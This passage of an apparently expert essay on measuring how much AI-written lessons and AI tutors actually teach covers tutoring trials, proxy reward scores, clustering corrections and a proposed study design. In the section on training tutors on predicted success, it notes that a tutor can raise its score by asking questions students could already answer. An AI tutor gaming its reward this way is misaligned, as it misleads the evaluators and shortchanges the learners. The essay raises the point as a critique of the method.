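On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 points better after a checked LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). Checked AI tutoring was therefore probably at least about as good, but it may not have been better.

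The trial tested learners, but it can't show whether the checking helped them, because no pupils received unchecked messages. The tutors sent 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, and a later review found just five factual errors. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and about 20% changed the tone. A score based on similarity to approved content would miss both problems, since they depend on the pupil's mood and the conversation so far.

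Students can also act on some feedback more than on other feedback of similar judged quality. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from a Berkeley programming course that used two versions of an AI tutor in different years. An LLM judge gave both versions similar marks on most of eight teaching criteria, but students acted on a larger share of the newer version's feedback, by 9 to 21 percentage points depending on the assignment. Students' ratings of the feedback's helpfulness were also more strongly associated with whether they used it, and used it correctly, than with its marks on the teaching criteria. The data came from real students, but the study didn't test what they had learned, and different students used each version.

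### Training on predicted success

Instead of comparing text with an approved example, a scorer can predict whether a student will succeed. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used such a scorer to train an AI mathematics tutor. They collected several possible replies at each point in a conversation and gave each one the score

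*s* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*

where *y* is the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct, *r* is an LLM judge's rating of the teaching, and λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance. They then trained a small language model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors, and the trained tutor's teaching ratings nearly matched GPT-4o's.

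No real learners took part, and GPT-3.5 played the students in the conversations used to train and test the tutor. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and on average they favoured the trained tutor. But their rankings barely agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) or with the predictor's (0.08). Such rankings can't show that the predictor would work with real learners.

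The scorer also rewards replies that students are likely to answer correctly, which is different from rewarding learning. In one conversation about the profit on strawberries, the trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2. The predictor put the chance of a correct answer at 0.84, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's harder request. Small steps can be good teaching, but a tutor can also raise its score by asking questions that students could already answer. Telling the two apart would require testing students after the conversation, without the tutor's help.

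Newer work tries to reward the change in a learner's answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors on learning gain, but the learner is a language model that stays unchanged during training. The paper warns that a tutor may adapt to this one model's failures, and that language models lack people's emotions, developmental misconceptions and limited working memory. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trains the simulated student on real learners' data and rewards the tutor when the simulated student's answer improves. This should make the reward more realistic, but the tutor still learns from predicted rather than actual improvement.

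*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined why a trained tutoring system raised exam scores. Almost none of the system's effect remained after the analysis accounted for either time spent on practice problems or the number of attempts. The system seems to have worked mainly by keeping students practising. The researchers didn't randomly assign practice time, so this explanation is less certain than the effect on exam scores. But if it is right, two equally clear lessons could teach very different amounts because learners persist longer with one of them, and a score for the text could miss that difference.

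### Asking a language model to predict test scores

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) had GPT-3.5 predict learning directly. Given a description of a pupil's skills, a mathematics worksheet and a test question, the model estimated the chance that the pupil would answer correctly after using the worksheet. The worksheet's score was the average of these estimates over all test questions. A second language model wrote new worksheets, guided by the scores of earlier ones.

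In the researchers' first test, GPT-3.5's predictions for 120 invented pupils reproduced two well-known findings about learning. One is the expertise reversal effect, in which detailed guidance helps beginners but can hold back people who already know the subject. The result is encouraging, but the model's training data may have included both findings, so predicting which of two new worksheets will teach more is a harder test.

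He-Yueya and colleagues asked teachers to compare the new worksheets but did not test the worksheets with pupils. The teachers' preferences correlated significantly with GPT-3.5's scores, but teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets that the model scored differently. Without pupils' results, it is impossible to tell whether those scores reflected a real difference that the teachers missed or the worksheets were equally good.

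The researchers originally tried using language models as simulated pupils. After reading some teaching material, the models often stopped simulating limited knowledge and answered perfectly. Newer models may do better, but simulated learners still need to be checked for this problem. Wu and colleagues partly avoided it by having their model answer without playing a role, on rules it was unlikely to have learned already.

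## What learner studies of this size can establish

The learner experiment had 360 readers but only 36 lessons, on 12 topics. The published tests treat each reader as independent evidence about the ranking, but if a lesson left out the point a question tested, all ten of its readers had to guess. Ten wrong answers caused by one omission are much weaker evidence than ten wrong answers from ten different lessons.

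### Ten readers of one lesson

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much readers of the same lesson have in common. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, it is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters, which here are lessons. With *n* readers per lesson, clustering multiplies the variance of a group's average by the design effect:

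design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

For ten readers, the design effect is 1 + 9ρ, where ρ should reflect only the differences between lessons that remain after allowing for topic, since all three groups studied the same 12 topics.

Dividing the published test statistic of 15.39 by the design effect gives an approximate correction.

| ρ | Design effect | Corrected statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
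| 0 | 1.00 | 15.4 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 10.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 8.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 5.5 | 0.064 |

The result stops being significant at the 0.05 level when ρ reaches about 0.17. A test for a steady trend from first to third place would stay significant until ρ reaches about 0.33. The two differences between neighbouring ranks each have a p-value of 0.049, so almost any clustering would raise both p-values above 0.05.

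For right-or-wrong answers, a ρ of 0.17 means that the share of readers who would answer correctly varies between lessons of the same rank on the same topic with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. That is a large spread, but it is possible when the test is a single question, because some lessons may omit the point it tests. Suppose again that 80% of readers answer correctly when their lesson covers the point and 25% when it doesn't. Then ρ would be about 0.14 if one lesson in ten omitted the point, and about 0.23 if one in five did. With a ρ of 0.23, the overall result would no longer be significant.

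Because the topics were balanced, the published test is more conservative than this suggests. It treats differences in difficulty between the 12 questions as random noise, even though they cancel out when the groups are compared. If topics account for 20% of the variance in answers, the right divisor is about 0.8 × (1 + 9ρ), and the result stays significant up to a ρ of about 0.25.

Anyone with the posted responses could estimate ρ, but should check which scale the software uses. According to *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, some programs report it on the latent scale of a logistic model. The design effect needs the correlation between the actual right-or-wrong answers of two people who read the same lesson.

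### Lessons as a sample

Whether the published test needs a correction for clustering depends on the claim. It needs none if the claim is only that these 12 first-ranked lessons taught more than these 12 third-ranked ones, because readers are then the only source of chance. But a platform wants to know about the lessons it will generate in the future. For that purpose, the 36 lessons are a sample too, and a different 36 might have given a different result.

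Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1973, when H. H. Clark criticised language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as if no other words existed. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, apply the argument to faces, word lists and therapists. If patients of a few therapists do better with a new treatment, the reason may be the therapists' skill rather than the treatment. An analysis that ignores differences between therapists will produce too many false positives. Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false-positive rate could be at least ten times its intended level.

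The learner experiment balanced its topics across ranks, so it is not such a case. Schuurman (2011) summarises work by Raaijmakers showing that matching or counterbalancing items greatly reduces the bias. However, each lesson appeared at only one rank, so an unusually good lesson could help only one group.

Adding readers can't solve this. Judd and colleagues show that when the number of stimuli stays fixed, the power of a study (its chance of detecting a real effect) often levels off below 100%, however many people take part. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli, the same as the number of lessons at each rank here. The standard error of the difference between two ranks shows why. With *q* lessons per rank, *n* readers per lesson and a total variance of *v* after allowing for topic, it is

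√[ 2*v* (ρ/*q* + (1 − ρ)/(*qn*)) ]

Adding lessons shrinks both terms, while adding readers shrinks only the second. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new stimuli, and often more of them. Giving the same 36 lessons to another 360 people would mostly show whether those lessons had been measured accurately.

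Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to this approach because researchers rarely draw their stimuli at random. He sees little point in elaborate models that generalise to a population nobody sampled, and would rather have five to ten well-chosen stimuli and look at the result for each one. In one study he reanalysed, which used 20 pairs of stories, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed. On average, they found it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where participants may have wanted to get the person help.

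The learner experiment doesn't establish whether the effect has the cause that researchers suppose, which is Simonsohn's concern, or whether the ranking will work on new topics, which is what a platform needs to know. A plot of the results by topic would help with both questions. If the whole lead came from three topics, someone could read the lessons on those topics and see what the third-ranked ones lacked.

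Such a plot needs careful reading because each lesson had only ten people. Even if the first-ranked lesson truly led the third-ranked one by 25 points on every topic, the third-ranked lesson would by chance win on about one of the 12 topics and tie on another. A sign test, which counts only which lesson led on each topic, would reach significance only if the first-ranked lesson led on at least 10 of the 12.

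### How precise the 25-point lead is

On the reconstructed counts, the 95% confidence interval for the lead of first-ranked over third-ranked lessons is about 13 to 37 percentage points, whichever of the two possible totals is right. A design effect of 1.9 widens the interval to about 8 to 42 points. Also allowing for the small number of topics, only 12, would widen it slightly more, to about 6 to 44.

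The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the first-ranked lessons taught more, but weak evidence of how much more. A difference of 8 percentage points would mean one extra correct answer for every 12 or 13 learners who got the first-ranked lesson instead of the third, while a difference of 42 would mean one for every two or three.

The difference between the first- and second-ranked lessons is harder to detect. If the true difference were 12.5 points, a study would need about 226 people per group for 80% power, ignoring clustering. The experiment had 120 per group, so its power was about 53%, or 31% with a design effect of 1.9. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the second-ranked lessons were worse.

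That design effect raises the requirement to about 430 people per group, provided that the new readers get new lessons. If researchers kept the same 12 lessons per rank, they would detect a 12.5-point difference only about half the time at a ρ of 0.10, even with unlimited readers.

### Why significant results tend to be too large

A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure the resulting overestimation with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but rises quickly once power falls below 50%.

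In one of their examples, a study of 2,972 people reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, statistically significant estimates from a study of that size would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

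In the learner experiment, the difference between first- and third-ranked lessons had to reach p < 0.017 to count as significant, which requires a lead of about 15 points. The table shows the expected results of repeating the experiment many times with new lessons and the same test, assuming a design effect of 1.9.

| True lead (points) | Chance of a significant lead | Average significant lead (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
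|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17% | 20 | 2.8 |
| 12.5 | 37% | 21 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 63% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 88% | 27 | 1.1 |

Significant results would look much the same whether the true lead was 7 points or 18. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist on estimating the likely true effect from evidence outside the study. No earlier experiment compares lessons ranked by similarity, so any outside figure is only a rough guide. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report one possible figure in their review of generative AI trials for the November edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). It comes from a trial by Chung and colleagues, in which 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. Adapting the order of practice problems to each student, rather than keeping it fixed, raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.15 standard deviations.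 On a right-or-wrong question, that would be about 7 points, while a lead of 25 points is about half a standard deviation.

A question asked minutes after a short lesson should show larger differences than a test at the end of a long course, so 7 points may be too low. But I think a true lead of 10 to 20 points is more likely than the 25 or more that the published figure suggests.

The bias comes from selection. If Molavi and colleagues would have published any result, their estimate is not too high on average, but readers mostly hear about experiments that worked. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, considers exaggeration ratios a poor tool for planning or interpreting studies, and would rather teach researchers to work out the smallest effect that could be statistically significant in their study. In a reply on the same page, Gelman defends the ratios as a way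 to understand what happens when people select results by significance. Both methods support the same caution about the learner experiment, because a lead below about 15 points could not have been statistically significant.

### What one question can measure

Each person answered one multiple-choice question, so the experiment tested 12 points of knowledge in all. Adding readers or lessons would not fix this outcome measure. If each person answered five questions on different points, readers of a lesson that omitted one point would lose at most a fifth of the score. This would reduce the clustering and test more of what the lesson taught.

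The question also came straight after the ten minutes of study. Trials with a later test have had mixed results. Walker and colleagues review a trial with 211 American undergraduates in which those who learned an unfamiliar technical topic with generative AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. In a trial with 58 high school students, those who used an interactive AI textbook still did better than those who used a static one after three to seven days. But in a study of an AI tutor on a mathematics platform, there was no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether such gains last longer than this.

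Transfer, the ability to use knowledge in a new situation, is harder still. In the slide-deck study, Wu and colleagues found that the AI learner answered 31–42% of new questions that followed a familiar pattern, but only 11–16% of those in a different setting. People can also produce good work without understanding it. Walker and colleagues describe a small trial in which beginners who used ChatGPT did well on a programming task but often couldn't explain the code.

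Results can also depend on who writes the test, and here the experts who approved the reference videos also wrote the questions. The reviewed trials don't isolate this effect, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of test. In one, teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave students more and better feedback. The students' revised work scored higher, but the students did no better on a later test. In another, personalised AI messages modestly improved midterm results in a large online course in Türkiye, but not final exam scores.

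Paid online participants have no exam to prepare for and no reason to remember the lesson. They may also look up the answers, which would probably raise every group's score and shrink the differences between groups. Molavi and colleagues don't report any check for this. Results from paid volunteers can also conflict with results from schools. Among 199 American college students recruited through Prolific, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who got hints first. In an earlier trial in Turkish high schools, students did better with a tutor that gave hints than with an ordinary chatbot. The two studies also used different tools, so the difference in participants may not explain the conflict.

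A short test with volunteers also can't show what happens when teachers use generated material day after day. Walker and colleagues describe a trial that gave secondary teachers in Türkiye a general AI tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told the students about the tool. Average test scores didn't change significantly, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

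These limits are common in the field. The March edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence. Many of them measured short-term outcomes in artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute session. By November, 52 of the 1,686 papers collected had strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added since March, 201 were randomised trials or similar designs, and 32 met the reviewers' standard. Some of those 32 had only 20 to 24 participants, so the learner experiment isn't small by comparison.

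### A study that would test the score

A better experiment would spend its money on topics before readers. Researchers who use faces or words often struggle to find enough of them, but a language model can write extra lessons for very little. The expensive part is getting teachers to write outcomes and questions for each topic. The study could work like this:

1. Teachers choose about 70 topics in several subjects and list the intended outcomes for each. Other teachers, who see only these lists, write the tests.
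2. For each topic, language models write six lessons within a narrow range of word counts, so that length can't explain the results.
3. The researchers pick four lessons per topic: the one most similar to an approved reference, the least similar one, the one an LLM judge prefers, and one at random. The random picks will cover the whole range of scores.
4. Each learner takes a pretest, then studies four lessons on unrelated topics, one chosen by each method, in random order.
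5. Learners answer several questions per topic straight afterwards and again a week later. Some questions ask them to do something new, such as write a short loop.

Because every learner studies a lesson from each of the four methods, differences in ability largely cancel out. Judd and colleagues recommend this crossed design wherever practical, but warn that one task can affect the next. The topics should therefore be unrelated.

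If ρ is 0.10 and each lesson has ten readers, a study needs about 72 topics to detect a 10-point difference between two methods with 80% power. That means 720 readings per method, or 2,880 across four methods. If each person read four lessons, the study would need 720 people, twice as many as the original experiment. Doubling the readers per lesson would reduce the number of topics only to about 55 and raise the readings per method to 1,100. These figures assume one question per reading, and asking several would improve the precision.

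The analysis could use a mixed model, which estimates the average effect of each method while allowing for several sources of chance:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β(method) + γ × pretest + topic + lesson + learner + question

The β terms are the effects of interest, and γ adjusts for what learners already knew. The last four terms are random effects, which represent the topics, lessons, learners and questions as samples from larger groups and allow an estimate of how much each kind varies. A second analysis could replace the method with each lesson's similarity score, minus its topic's average, to see whether learning rises steadily with the score.

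Some people still won't return after a week, and a mixed model handles their missing answers properly only if the answers are missing at random, which Judd and colleagues consider very doubtful. A dull lesson might lose its least interested readers and so appear to teach better than it did. The similarity score and the LLM judge will also sometimes choose the same lesson. If they agree on half the topics, the average difference between them halves, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many topics.

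Including random and lowest-scoring lessons would show where the score is useful. If learners given the least similar lessons learned much less and the other three groups tied, a platform could use similarity to discard bad drafts but would gain nothing by always choosing the most similar one. If the most similar lessons also taught more than random lessons of equal length, choosing the top draft would be worthwhile, and the comparison with the LLM judge would show whether the cheaper method led to less learning.
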